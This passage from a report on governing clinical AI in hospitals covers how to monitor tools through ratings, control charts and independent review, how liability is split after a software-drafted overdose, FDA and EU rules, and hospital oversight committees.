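| Users | 28 senior physicians | 1,028 physicians, nurses and students |
| Conversations | 482 | 14,910 |
| Ratings | 47 (25 positive, 22 negative) | 190 (90 positive, 100 negative) |
| Share of answers rated | 5.8% | Under 1% |

The 1,028 users left only 190 ratings, so at least four in five never rated anything. Griot and colleagues suggest that the pilot's volunteers were keener than most and knew that researchers were watching them. Even in the pilot, clinicians had little time, could carry on without leaving a rating, and saw no reason to make extra clicks to rate an answer that was good enough.

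The ratings can't show how often the assistant was wrong. About half were negative, but people tend to rate answers that are unusually bad or unusually good. Dividing the 100 negative ratings by some 20,000 answers gives 0.5 percent, but the share of faulty answers could be higher because most users who noticed a fault may have said nothing.

Some individual ratings were also misleading. One physician gave a thumbs-up but commented that the assistant had described an eye operation inaccurately. Another reported a hallucination (invented information) because the assistant had written that the team was considering palliative care, which the physician said was true but not in the notes.

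The reports still helped find specific faults. One user noticed that the assistant seemed to have imaging reports but not pathology results, and the team found that the hospital's system had not indexed them correctly. Random sampling could take a long time to reveal a fault like that. Staff at UCSF are building language models to pick out the most serious safety problems from clinicians' reports, which should speed up the response but can't find problems that nobody reported.

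Griot and colleagues recommend reviewing a sample of conversations and using a second model to look for unsafe answers. The hospital's clinicians sent about 900 messages a week. Reviewing 20 answers a week, at eight minutes each, would take under three hours a week and produce about 450 reviewed answers over the same five months, more than twice the number of ratings. If 3 percent contained a serious error, the margin of error would be about 1.6 percentage points, precise enough to tell a 3 percent error rate from a 10 percent one, which isn't possible with the ratings.

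### When the override rate changes

A control chart helps a hospital decide whether a monthly figure has changed by more than chance. Suppose software that flags possible clots on lung scans raises 400 alerts a month, and radiologists have long overridden 12 percent of them. Some months will be higher and some lower. The standard deviation, or sigma, is the usual size of that variation:

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 400) = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points

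The conventional limits are three standard deviations above and below the average, here about 7 and 17 percent. If nothing has changed, only about three months in 1,000 will fall outside them. One month the override rate falls to 5 percent, with 20 overrides instead of the usual 48. A drop that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The vendor may have improved the software, leaving fewer false alerts to override, or the radiologists may have stopped checking. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues faced the same uncertainty when the radiologists they studied began rejecting fewer flags. An independent review can distinguish between these explanations, but the override rate can't. Radiologists who see neither the software's output nor the original report could re-read a random 100 of the 380 scans on which their colleagues accepted the alert. The table gives invented but plausible figures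 for what they might find.

| In one month | Before the fall | Better software | Less checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alerts among 400 | 40 | 12 | 40 |
| Alerts overridden | 48 | 20 | 20 |
| False alerts accepted | 10 | 3 | 28 |
| False alerts expected in 100 accepted ones | About 3 | About 1 | About 7 |

If the reviewers find seven false alerts, the radiologists are probably checking less, and if they find only one, the software has probably improved. Three or four would be ambiguous, and the reviewers would need to read more scans. Reading the first 100 scans takes a little over eight hours at five minutes each.

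Marcus Schabacker, the head of ECRI, a nonprofit that works on medical device safety, made a similar point about X-rays, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). A hospital can require a clinician to look at every image, but it can't tell from a brief glance how often she catches an important error. It has to decide what she should check and then audit whether the check works.

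Control charts are slow to detect gradual change. If the override rate slipped from 12 to 8 percent over a year, no single month would cross the limit. A common extra rule is to investigate when the rate stays on the same side of the average for eight months in a row, which would happen by chance in less than 1 percent of eight-month periods. The hospital should also keep the original 12 percent as its average, because recalculating it every few months would make a slow decline in checking look normal.

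The method is weaker still in a small hospital. With 40 alerts a month, three sigma is about 15 percentage points, which puts the lower limit below zero. Radiologists could stop overriding altogether and the chart would not signal it that month. Combining three months raises the lower limit to about 3 percent, but the hospital then waits a quarter for each result.

A steady override rate can also hide problems. If the software starts to raise more false alerts while the radiologists check less carefully, the rate could stay at 12 percent. A hospital therefore needs a small independent review every quarter, even when the rate looks normal.

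### When a useful tool looks inaccurate

A tool can appear to get worse because clinicians are using it well. Suppose an alert predicts which patients will deteriorate within a day. Among 1,000 patients, 100 would deteriorate if nobody acted on the alert. It flags 70 of them, along with 130 who would not. Staff respond to every flag, and early treatment prevents 40 of the 70 from deteriorating.

| | Nobody acts on the alert | Staff act on it |
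|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 70 of 200 | 30 of 200 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 30 of 800 | 30 of 800 |
| Flags that appear correct | 35% | 15% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 70% | 50% |

The software is the same in both columns, and 40 patients in the second column avoided harm. Yet a dashboard would show a sharp drop in accuracy, and a committee that saw only the dashboard might switch the software off. Retraining the model on these records could do even more damage, because it would learn that patients like those 40 are at low risk. Sepsis alerts can have the opposite problem and look more accurate than they are, as described earlier.

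To measure accuracy properly, the hospital needs some patients whose care the alert didn't influence. It could hide the alert on randomly chosen wards for a few weeks while the tool keeps running in the background. It could then check the predictions against what happened to patients on those wards, and see whether the alert helps by comparing how many patients deteriorated there and on wards where the alert was on. In the example, 100 of every 1,000 patients deteriorate without the alert and 60 with it, a difference of 4 percentage points. With 1,000 patients in each group, the margin of error on that difference would be about 2.4 percentage points, and wider in practice because patients on the same ward share staff.

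The best time to compare patients with and without the alert is during the launch, when some wards have to wait for the tool anyway. Once there is good evidence that the alert works, hiding it is hard to justify. Later, the hospital can compare patients just below the alert level with those at or just above it. If the level is 20, patients who score 19 and 20 are nearly alike, but only a score of 20 triggers an alert. If the patients who score 20 do better, the alert is probably the reason. This method needs many patients and doesn't measure the alert's effect on those with much higher scores.

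Turning the alert off for a period can also exaggerate its benefit. Nurses who are used to a pop-up may look less actively for deterioration when it is missing, as the Polish endoscopists may have done without their software. Wards without the alert would then do worse than they did before the hospital bought the tool.

### How many hospitals test their tools?

The latest national figures on testing come from a 2024 survey of American hospitals, about half of which responded. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports what hospitals with predictive AI had checked using their own data.

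| Type of check | At least a few models | All or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after introduction | 79% | 58% |

Testing had become more thorough since 2023, when 63 percent of hospitals had checked all or most of their models for accuracy and 44 percent for bias. It is easy to confuse the share of hospitals that monitored all or most of their models with the share that monitored at least a few. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* and *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* both report that 58.1 percent of hospitals monitored their models after introduction. In Chang and colleagues' breakdown, that figure matches the share that monitored all or most of their models, while 79 percent monitored at least a few.

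Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) found in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* that 46.7 percent of hospitals using predictive models made all three checks on most or all of their models, while 32.6 percent made none of them that consistently.

Large hospitals test more than small ones, but belonging to a group of hospitals makes a much bigger difference.

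| Checked all or most models, 2024 | Accuracy | Bias | After introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small hospitals (under 100 beds) | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Large hospitals (400 beds or more) | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Independent hospitals | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Members of a hospital group | 76% | 62% | 62% |

A small hospital in a group can presumably use the group's analysts and test results, while an independent hospital needs its own. These percentages cover only hospitals that used predictive AI, and just 37 percent of independent hospitals did.

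The national survey probably gives too favourable a picture, because hospitals reported on themselves and could count one test three years ago as an evaluation. About 15 percent of hospitals didn't know whether they had checked their models for accuracy, even though the survey was meant to be answered by the person who knew most about the hospital's IT. No question specifically covered whether clinicians follow right output and reject wrong output. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* reports interviews in May and June 2026 with 27 American health leaders, who used "validation" in different ways. Some meant checking that a tool fitted the workflow, while others meant tracking accuracy, bias and drift over time. Of the organisations using outside vendors' tools, 92 percent had evaluated them, but only 44 percent of leaders had a dedicated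 testing environment.

The share of US hospitals using generative AI inside the health record rose from 31.5 percent in 2024 to 61 percent in 2025, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). These tools are harder to audit than a risk score because there is no single right answer to compare with the output.

Auditing many AI tools takes a lot of staff time. TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management* reports that Inova Health in Virginia has about 70 AI features in use and adds 12 or more a month. Mount Sinai in New York has more than 100 uses of AI, and a dedicated team tests the riskier ones before launch and monitors them afterwards. Reviewing 100 tools for eight hours each per quarter would take 3,200 hours a year, or nearly two full-time jobs. It makes sense to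 review a sepsis alert every quarter and a scheduling tool once a year, provided somebody has checked which patients the scheduling tool puts at a disadvantage.

### Pooling results between hospitals

Hospitals with too few cases of their own can pool their audit results. If a hospital has 50 patients with sepsis and its tool catches 60 percent of them, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. If 20 such hospitals combine their results, it falls to about 3 points. The combined figure is good evidence of how a version of the software performs overall, but weaker evidence of how it performs at any one hospital, since the same sepsis model can perform quite differently in Michigan and Ohio.

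The American College of Radiology, a professional body, runs a registry called Assess-AI, which compares the results of imaging departments' AI tools with the radiologists' reports. Departments can also see how they differ from other sites, which could help to locate a fault. A fall in agreement at one hospital just after it replaces a scanner would suggest that the scanner is the cause, while a fall at every site after a software update would suggest that the update is. However, agreement can rise without the tool becoming more accurate. If radiologists begin to accept the software's mistakes, the tool will seem to have improved. To detect that, a registry would need some independently reviewed scans, or later results such as biopsies.

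ECRI is working on a broader scheme. Schabacker said in November 2026 that it had received a contract from the Food and Drug Administration to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use, and that it was looking for American hospitals to take part. He gave no timetable. ECRI has also opened its existing network for reporting device problems to AI, and has received the first reports. As with the ratings in Brussels, nobody knows how many problems go unreported. But such a network is good at revealing rare faults, because an error that each hospital sees once a year may look like bad luck until 30 hospitals describe the same one.

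### When to restrict a tool or switch it off

A hospital should decide before launch which findings would lead it to restrict a tool, because afterwards some staff will like it and the hospital will have a contract to justify. Researchers at the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden have developed such a framework, called AEGIS, according to Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία*. It uses rules set in advance to approve each new version of a model, approve it with conditions, refer it for clinical review, or reject it. A separate alarm covers the version already in use.

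The limits should depend on how much work the tool creates and what it finds. One in six alerts from the fictional sepsis score is correct. If a nurse takes five minutes to check each alert, she spends 30 minutes for every patient with sepsis found this way. If the hospital decides that up to an hour is worthwhile, the limit is one correct alert in 12. A review of 200 alerts is usually enough to distinguish the two rates, because about 33 would be correct if nothing had changed and about 17 at the limit.

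Other findings call for different responses, and some can't wait for a sample.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The tool shows one patient's data in another's chart, or its scores stop updating | Switch it off at once, everywhere |
| The vendor changes the model without notice | Go back to the old version, or hide the output until a silent run is complete |
| Fewer than one alert in 12 is correct | Raise the alert level or limit the alert to wards where it still does well, after checking whether successful treatment explains the fall |
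| The tool misses far more cases in one group of patients | Stop using it for that group, and tell staff why |
| The tool is accurate, but clinicians accept most of its errors | Change the display or the training; restrict the tool if a second review finds no improvement |
| Nobody has reviewed the tool by the due date | Suspend it if staff can safely work without it; otherwise review it within a month |

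Switching a tool off has risks, because staff may have stopped making the checks it replaced, and an imperfect alert may still be better than none. The hospital therefore needs a fallback that staff have practised, such as routine observations at fixed times. Restricting part of the tool is often safer than switching it all off. For example, if an AI scribe gets drug changes wrong, the hospital can turn off its draft plans but still use it to record the patient's history.

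Schabacker urged hospitals to decide, before they introduce a tool, who has the authority to act. Health Data Management lists three such decisions: overriding the tool for one patient, suspending it across a unit, and bringing it back. The clinician at the bedside must have the authority to override it. The hospital also needs someone on duty at all hours who can suspend it without waiting for a committee, and drills can show whether that person knows how.

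A hospital can wait to bring a tool back, and it needs better evidence than the vendor's word that the fault is gone. It could run the corrected version without showing clinicians its output, review a sample, and then restore the tool on one ward before the others. The hospital in Brussels tests new models in a similar way, first on medical exam questions and its own standard tasks, then with selected physicians for a set period. It releases or rejects each model based on their feedback. Even the pilot's volunteers rated only about one answer in 17, so it would be safer to have reviewers check a set of answers against the charts as well. The hospital also needs to tell staff what it fixed, or they may keep dismissing good alerts.

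## Who is accountable for an error made with a built-in tool?

A patient harmed by an AI-assisted decision may have a claim against the clinician, the hospital, the vendor or all three. Who pays depends on what each of them did, what their contracts say and where the patient lives. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) write in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that in the United States it is unclear who has to set the rules for medical AI, test the models and pay when something goes wrong.

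### A dose copied from last year

In a fictional case, a physician is treating an 80-kilogram man for a blood clot in his leg. On her morning round she says, "Let's put him back on enoxaparin," and software that listens to the conversation drafts the order. Enoxaparin is an injected blood thinner that leaves the body through the kidneys. The software copies the dose from last year's order, 80 milligrams every 12 hours, which was right at the time. His kidneys have become much weaker since then, so he now needs 80 milligrams only once a day. The physician signs the order along with five others, and a hospital pharmacist approves it. The man gets twice the daily dose he should, and on the third day he has a serious stomach bleed.

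| | What they could have known | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | That morning's kidney result was in the chart, but the screen didn't show that the dose came from an old order | Compared the dose with the kidney result, which takes about 30 seconds |
| Hospital | Staff had reported 11 similar doses in three months, all filed as ordinary prescribing errors | Had the software leave the dose blank for drugs that depend on the kidneys |
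| Vendor | Its own tests showed that the software copied the latest dose, however old | Displayed the date of the old order, or checked the dose against the kidney result |

The physician could have stopped this overdose, but the hospital and the vendor could have prevented all the similar ones too. Of the three, she knew the least about the software, since nothing on her screen showed that it had filled in a dose she never mentioned. The pharmacist's check added less protection than it seems to, because he took her signature as evidence that a doctor had chosen the dose.

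### Who pays

An American court would judge the physician under malpractice law, which varies by state. The patient generally has to show that the physician took less care than a reasonably competent doctor would have, and that this caused his injury. Doctors are supposed to check kidney function before prescribing enoxaparin, so he would have a strong case. She could say that the software proposed the dose, but she signed the order.

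The hospital is usually liable for the negligence of its employees, including the pharmacist and, if it employs her, the physician. Many courts would also consider whether the hospital itself was negligent, for example by installing the software without testing it. The patient's lawyer would probably cite the 11 earlier reports as evidence that the hospital should have known about the problem.

Courts decide what counts as reasonable care partly by looking at guidance from reputable organisations, as Palmieri and colleagues explain. A physician could cite guidance that tells hospitals to test and monitor AI, and argue that the hospital was responsible. A small hospital that can't afford to follow such guidance is in a difficult position, although a court may take its limited resources into account.

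Product liability covers harm from defective products. The patient could argue that the vendor designed the software badly, because it reused old doses without checking them, or that the vendor failed to warn doctors about this. The vendor would probably reply that the software only drafts orders and that a doctor has to review each one. American courts haven't settled whether software is a product. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as one, and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

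The contract between the hospital and the vendor can move the cost of an error from one to the other, but it doesn't bind the patient, who never signed it. The most important term is usually the indemnity, a promise by one side to cover the other's losses. Suppose the damages are $1 million and a jury assigns 30 percent of the fault to the physician, 45 percent to the hospital and 25 percent to the vendor. The hospital employs the physician, so it pays her share.

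| What the contract says | Hospital's final cost | Vendor's final cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about such losses | $750,000 | $250,000 |
| The vendor covers the hospital's losses from software errors, up to $400,000 | $350,000 | $650,000 |
| The hospital covers the vendor's losses from any clinical use | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Under the third contract, the vendor pays nothing for a fault in its own design, so it has less reason to fix it. The physician has probably never seen the contract. Even if she pays nothing herself, a malpractice payment on her behalf is recorded in a federal database that hospitals check before letting a doctor practise there.

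### How mock jurors judge radiologists

There are few verdicts on medical AI, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment led by Michael Bernstein with more than 1,300 people. Participants read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing a brain bleed or lung cancer. In some versions, the radiologist had used AI, which had either found the abnormality or also missed it.

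Participants blamed the radiologist more for missing an abnormality if the AI had found it. In that situation, 72.9 percent judged against the radiologist, according to *AI Radiology Reduces Errors and Transparency Reduces Lawsuits*, a post by AZmed, a company that sells imaging AI. Bernstein warns that this added blame could leave a radiologist worse off in court than having no AI at all. When the AI had also missed the abnormality, its agreement gave the radiologist little protection, according to the podcast Code & Cure.

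These reactions could encourage over-reliance. The jurors knew that the AI was right, but a radiologist looking at a flag doesn't know whether it is correct. If half of the flags at her hospital are false, she has to reject many of them to do her job well. If she worries about juries, she might accept doubtful flags and send patients for tests they don't need.

Telling jurors the AI's error rates reduced this effect, making them side with the patient less often, according to 2 Minute Medicine, which summarises medical studies. The rates given were the false discovery rate, which is the share of the AI's flags that are wrong, and the false omission rate, which is the share of unflagged scans that do contain an abnormality. A hospital that measures these rates on its own patients is therefore also collecting evidence that could help defend its doctors.

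A follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested whether the radiologist's way of working matters. Its 282 participants read about a patient with a suspected stroke. AI flagged a brain bleed on the CT scan, but the radiologist missed it. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleeding and caused permanent injury, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). Nearly 75 percent of participants thought the radiologist had failed in his duty of care when he had read the scan once, compared with 53 percent when he had read it twice. If the two groups were about the same size, the difference has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

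The patient suffered the same injury in both versions, so the jurors were presumably rewarding the radiologist for appearing careful. A hospital might introduce second readings to protect its doctors in court. If each second reading took a minute, a radiologist who reads 60 scans a day would spend an hour on them. That may be worthwhile if second readings catch more errors, but the experiment didn't test whether they do.

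The participants read short summaries and gave individual opinions, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case. The experiments also concerned missed findings rather than wrong treatment. The closest equivalent to the copied dose is the version in which the radiologist and the AI were both wrong. The AI's agreement did little to help the radiologist in that version, so the physician who signed for enoxaparin would probably get little sympathy for following the software.

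### Does a human in the loop make a tool safe?

Vendors and hospitals often defend a tool by saying it has a "human in the loop", meaning a person has to approve its output before it takes effect. The idea also influences regulation. Palmieri and colleagues attribute part of the gap in federal oversight to the Food and Drug Administration's decision to focus on AI that works without a physician in the loop.

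Human review makes the tool safe only if the reviewers catch enough of its errors. Suppose the fictional hospital's software drafts 10,000 drug orders a month, and 50 of them contain a dangerous dose. If physicians catch 30 of those and pharmacists catch ten of the remaining 20, ten reach patients, even though the hospital could truthfully report that two professionals had approved every order it filled.

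Those two checks still stopped four-fifths of the errors, so human review is much better than none. But to know whether the tool is an improvement, the hospital has to compare the ten overdoses with the number that occurred when doctors wrote their own orders. Patients are safer with the tool if there were 15 a month then, but in more danger if there were five.

In practice, clinicians miss many errors. They accepted a quarter of the wrong heart-rhythm diagnoses described earlier, and physicians trained in AI followed planted mistakes. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) quotes a European Parliament opinion warning that a human in the loop can't correct the system in every case, because people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement.

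There is nevertheless a good case for giving the clinician final responsibility. She can examine the patient, talk to him and look at today's blood results. Neither a vendor's engineers nor a hospital committee can decide whether he needs enoxaparin. If no one person had to answer for the order, everyone involved could assume that someone else had checked it. The patient also needs someone who can explain the decision and change it. Doctors already take responsibility for decisions based on laboratory machines whose workings they can't inspect.

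The comparison with laboratory machines also shows a flaw in the argument. A doctor trusts a potassium result because the laboratory calibrates its machine and answers for it, and nobody expects her to find the machine's faults by repeating the test. But the hospital does expect her to find the faults of software that drafts orders, even though it often bought the software because she was short of time. Fully checking every draft could take her an hour a day, as calculated earlier, and her schedule may leave ten minutes. Blaming her for an error in a draft she had no time to check changes neither her schedule nor the software, so another physician could easily make the same mistake.

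It seems fairer to hold the clinician responsible for what she could reasonably have checked, given the time and information she had. She deserves some of the blame for the copied dose, because the kidney result was in the chart and the danger is well known. The hospital and the vendor deserve more, because they could have found out that the software kept making this mistake. But if the screen had read "dose copied from last year's order; kidney function now low" and she had signed anyway, she would deserve most of the blame.

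### The FDA's test of independent review

In the United States, whether the FDA regulates decision-support software as a medical device depends partly on whether a clinician can check its reasoning. Software for clinicians escapes device regulation if it meets four conditions in a 2016 law, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
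2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as test results and guidelines.
3. It supports a clinician's decision and doesn't replace or direct her judgement.
4. It lets her independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA (2026) recommends that software meet the fourth condition by stating its purpose and intended patients, identifying the information it uses, and explaining in plain language how its developers built and tested it. The software should also flag missing or unexpected patient data. In the FDA's view, software for urgent decisions can't meet this condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review this information. The agency adds that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly. A sepsis alert therefore counts as a device, even if it includes a thorough explanation.

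The guidance is final, though not legally binding. The FDA issued it on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a slightly corrected version on 29 January. The 2022 guidance dealt with urgent decisions under the third condition. The FDA has moved them to the fourth without changing its overall approach, and still hasn't defined which decisions are urgent, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA also says it won't enforce device rules against software that makes a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

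It's unclear how the FDA would classify the fictional order software. Writing down a dose the physician spoke isn't a recommendation, but filling in a dose she didn't mention looks more like one. She also couldn't review the basis for that dose, because the screen didn't show where it came from. On that reading, the software would fail the fourth condition and count as a device. The vendor might answer that the software only reuses doctors' earlier orders.

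The fourth condition concerns what the software is meant to let clinicians do, not what they actually do. In its examples, the FDA assumes a clinician has "sufficient time and training" to understand the evidence. Choosing a treatment for chronic kidney disease is rarely urgent, but a doctor who has 15 seconds to do it can't review the evidence any better than in an emergency. The hospital controls how much time she has, and the FDA's test doesn't measure it.

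Many tools fall outside FDA regulation. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* lists generative AI assistants and models that hospitals build themselves as frequent examples. If vendors stop supplying model cards once HTI-5 takes effect, a hospital that buys an unregulated tool will depend more on its own tests and contracts.

### The duty not to discriminate

Under a separate rule, 45 CFR 92.210, hospitals that receive federal money must not use "patient care decision support tools" to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, whether or not the tool counts as a device. They also have an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use any of these characteristics as inputs, and must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one, according to the text of the rule in CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination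 in the use of patient care decision support tools*. The rule also covers paper flowcharts for triage, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*.

On 22 October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the regulation that contains Section 92.210, to the extent that they covered gender identity. Section 92.210 was not one of those parts, and a government notice of 2 June 2026 in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the remaining provisions are in force.

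If the order software estimated kidney function to work out a dose, the hospital would probably have to examine it under this rule, because the usual formulas include age and sex. Including these characteristics isn't necessarily discrimination, since kidneys tend to weaken with age, but the hospital would need to check that the software didn't give women or older patients worse doses. A hospital that searches for risky inputs can also miss a discriminatory tool. An algorithm that predicts need from past costs, like the one Bonta cited, may use none of the listed characteristics, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

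### Automation bias in European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires companies that develop high-risk AI to enable the people who oversee it to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The companies must also enable these people to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias.

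Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the EU AI Act makes only the developer responsible for awareness of automation bias, even though the bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system. It can result from the software's design, the person using it, or the organisation around her. Hospitals do have to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills, but Article 14 doesn't give them the duty of awareness. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect this duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that someone was biased often requires knowing what the right decision would have been. They propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on automation bias.

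Awareness of automation bias is also a weak remedy. A developer might try to satisfy the requirement with a warning about it in the user manual or on the login screen, but the physician wouldn't have learned from that warning that the enoxaparin dose was a year old.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). It also weakened a duty already in force, which required organisations that use AI to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. Now the Commission and national governments are to help them develop that understanding.

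The requirements for medical devices could change again before August 2028. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* reported that the provisional agreement on the Omnibus left devices subject to both the AI Act and the EU's device regulations. But the Commission has proposed making the device regulations the main framework, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

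### Owners and committees

Hospitals can decide who is responsible for a tool before anything goes wrong. The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) in 2025. It recommends a formal structure for overseeing AI, led by someone with technical expertise, and regular reports to the hospital's board. It also recommends checking tools that inform clinical decisions more often than those that do administrative work. The advice is voluntary, and Palmieri and colleagues noted that the Joint Commission had not made it a condition of accreditation. The Joint Commission also planned a voluntary AI certification for 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*.

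One person can lead a hospital's work on AI but can't follow every tool closely, so each tool also needs a named owner. The deputy chief pharmacist would be a sensible owner for the order software. She would recognise a pattern of wrong doses and, with the right authority, could turn off the copying of old doses the same day, which a committee that meets monthly couldn't do.

Emory Healthcare in Atlanta encourages clinical specialties to review their own AI tools and tries to keep most decisions away from a central committee. Its chief AI officer, Nabile Safdar, told Becker's Hospital Review that a single committee can become a "choke point". Emory passes a decision upwards if it involves certain triggers, such as AI that acts autonomously with patients, AI agents, conflicts of interest or unauthorised use of AI.

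The order software probably wouldn't set off any of those four triggers. Physicians use it, not patients, and its orders need a signature. A specialty could reasonably conclude that nobody else needed to review it, yet one of its errors could kill someone. Emory may have other triggers that would apply. A hospital copying the approach should add a trigger based on how much harm an error could do if the clinician missed it, because a clinician can sign an order without noticing the error.

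The little direct evidence available suggests that many AI committees don't have enough staff. Palmieri and colleagues attribute the gaps in local testing described earlier to the expertise and money that testing requires. Nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and small hospitals may lack the expertise to audit a tool for bias. Large hospitals can struggle too. Inova Health adds 12 new AI features a month, so a committee that met for two hours a month would have ten minutes for each.

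Palmieri and colleagues question whether thousands of hospitals should each do this work. Hospitals can rely on state licensing agencies instead of assessing every doctor's competence from scratch, but no such agency exists for AI. The Coalition for Health AI has proposed a network of private laboratories to test algorithms for everyone. The Trump administration opposes the idea, and critics worry that the coalition, which has many industry members, could entrench the largest vendors. A shared laboratory could have discovered once, for every hospital, that the order software copied old doses. Each hospital would still have to find out how often this happened with its own records and whether its staff noticed.

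### Incident reports that name the software

The fictional hospital learned nothing from 11 reports of copied doses because its reporting form had no field for AI. If staff filed 400 reports of prescribing errors in those three months, the 11 were less than 3 percent of the total and could easily have looked unrelated. If the form had included a field for the order software, the software's owner might have seen that 11 of the 14 reports involving it described the same fault.

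Staff may not know whether AI was involved, so asking them isn't enough. The physician thought she had signed an ordinary order. The reporting system could fill in the tool, its version and the original draft from the log, and the clinician could then describe what happened.

The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI recommend that hospitals treat AI errors and near misses like other safety events, and share them confidentially with an independent organisation. Sharing them would help other hospitals that use the same software, and confidentiality makes staff more willing to report. A physician who expects to take all the blame for an error in a copied dose has a strong reason to correct it without telling the tool's owner.

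### What to tell patients

Under the same advice, hospitals should notify patients "when appropriate" if AI directly affects their care, and obtain consent "where and when relevant". Palmieri and colleagues point out that this wording leaves the hard questions unanswered. Doctors don't normally ask permission for each instrument they use, and it isn't clear what patients should do when told that AI helped read their scans. If every report carries the same notice, patients will probably ignore it, as clinicians ignore labels that appear everywhere.

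A notice is more useful if the patient can act on it. If software books an appointment or answers a message without a clinician, the patient needs to know how to reach a person. California's AB 3030, which took effect in January 2025, follows this reasoning by requiring a notice on clinical messages that generative AI has written for patients, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them. The exemption makes sense only if the professional has read the message, but a record system may show only that the professional sent it.

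After an error, the patient should learn what part the software played. If the hospital tells the man with the stomach bleed only that his doctor prescribed too much enoxaparin, he will have no reason to ask how the software chose the dose. He may sue the doctor and never consider the vendor, while the software keeps copying old doses for other patients.
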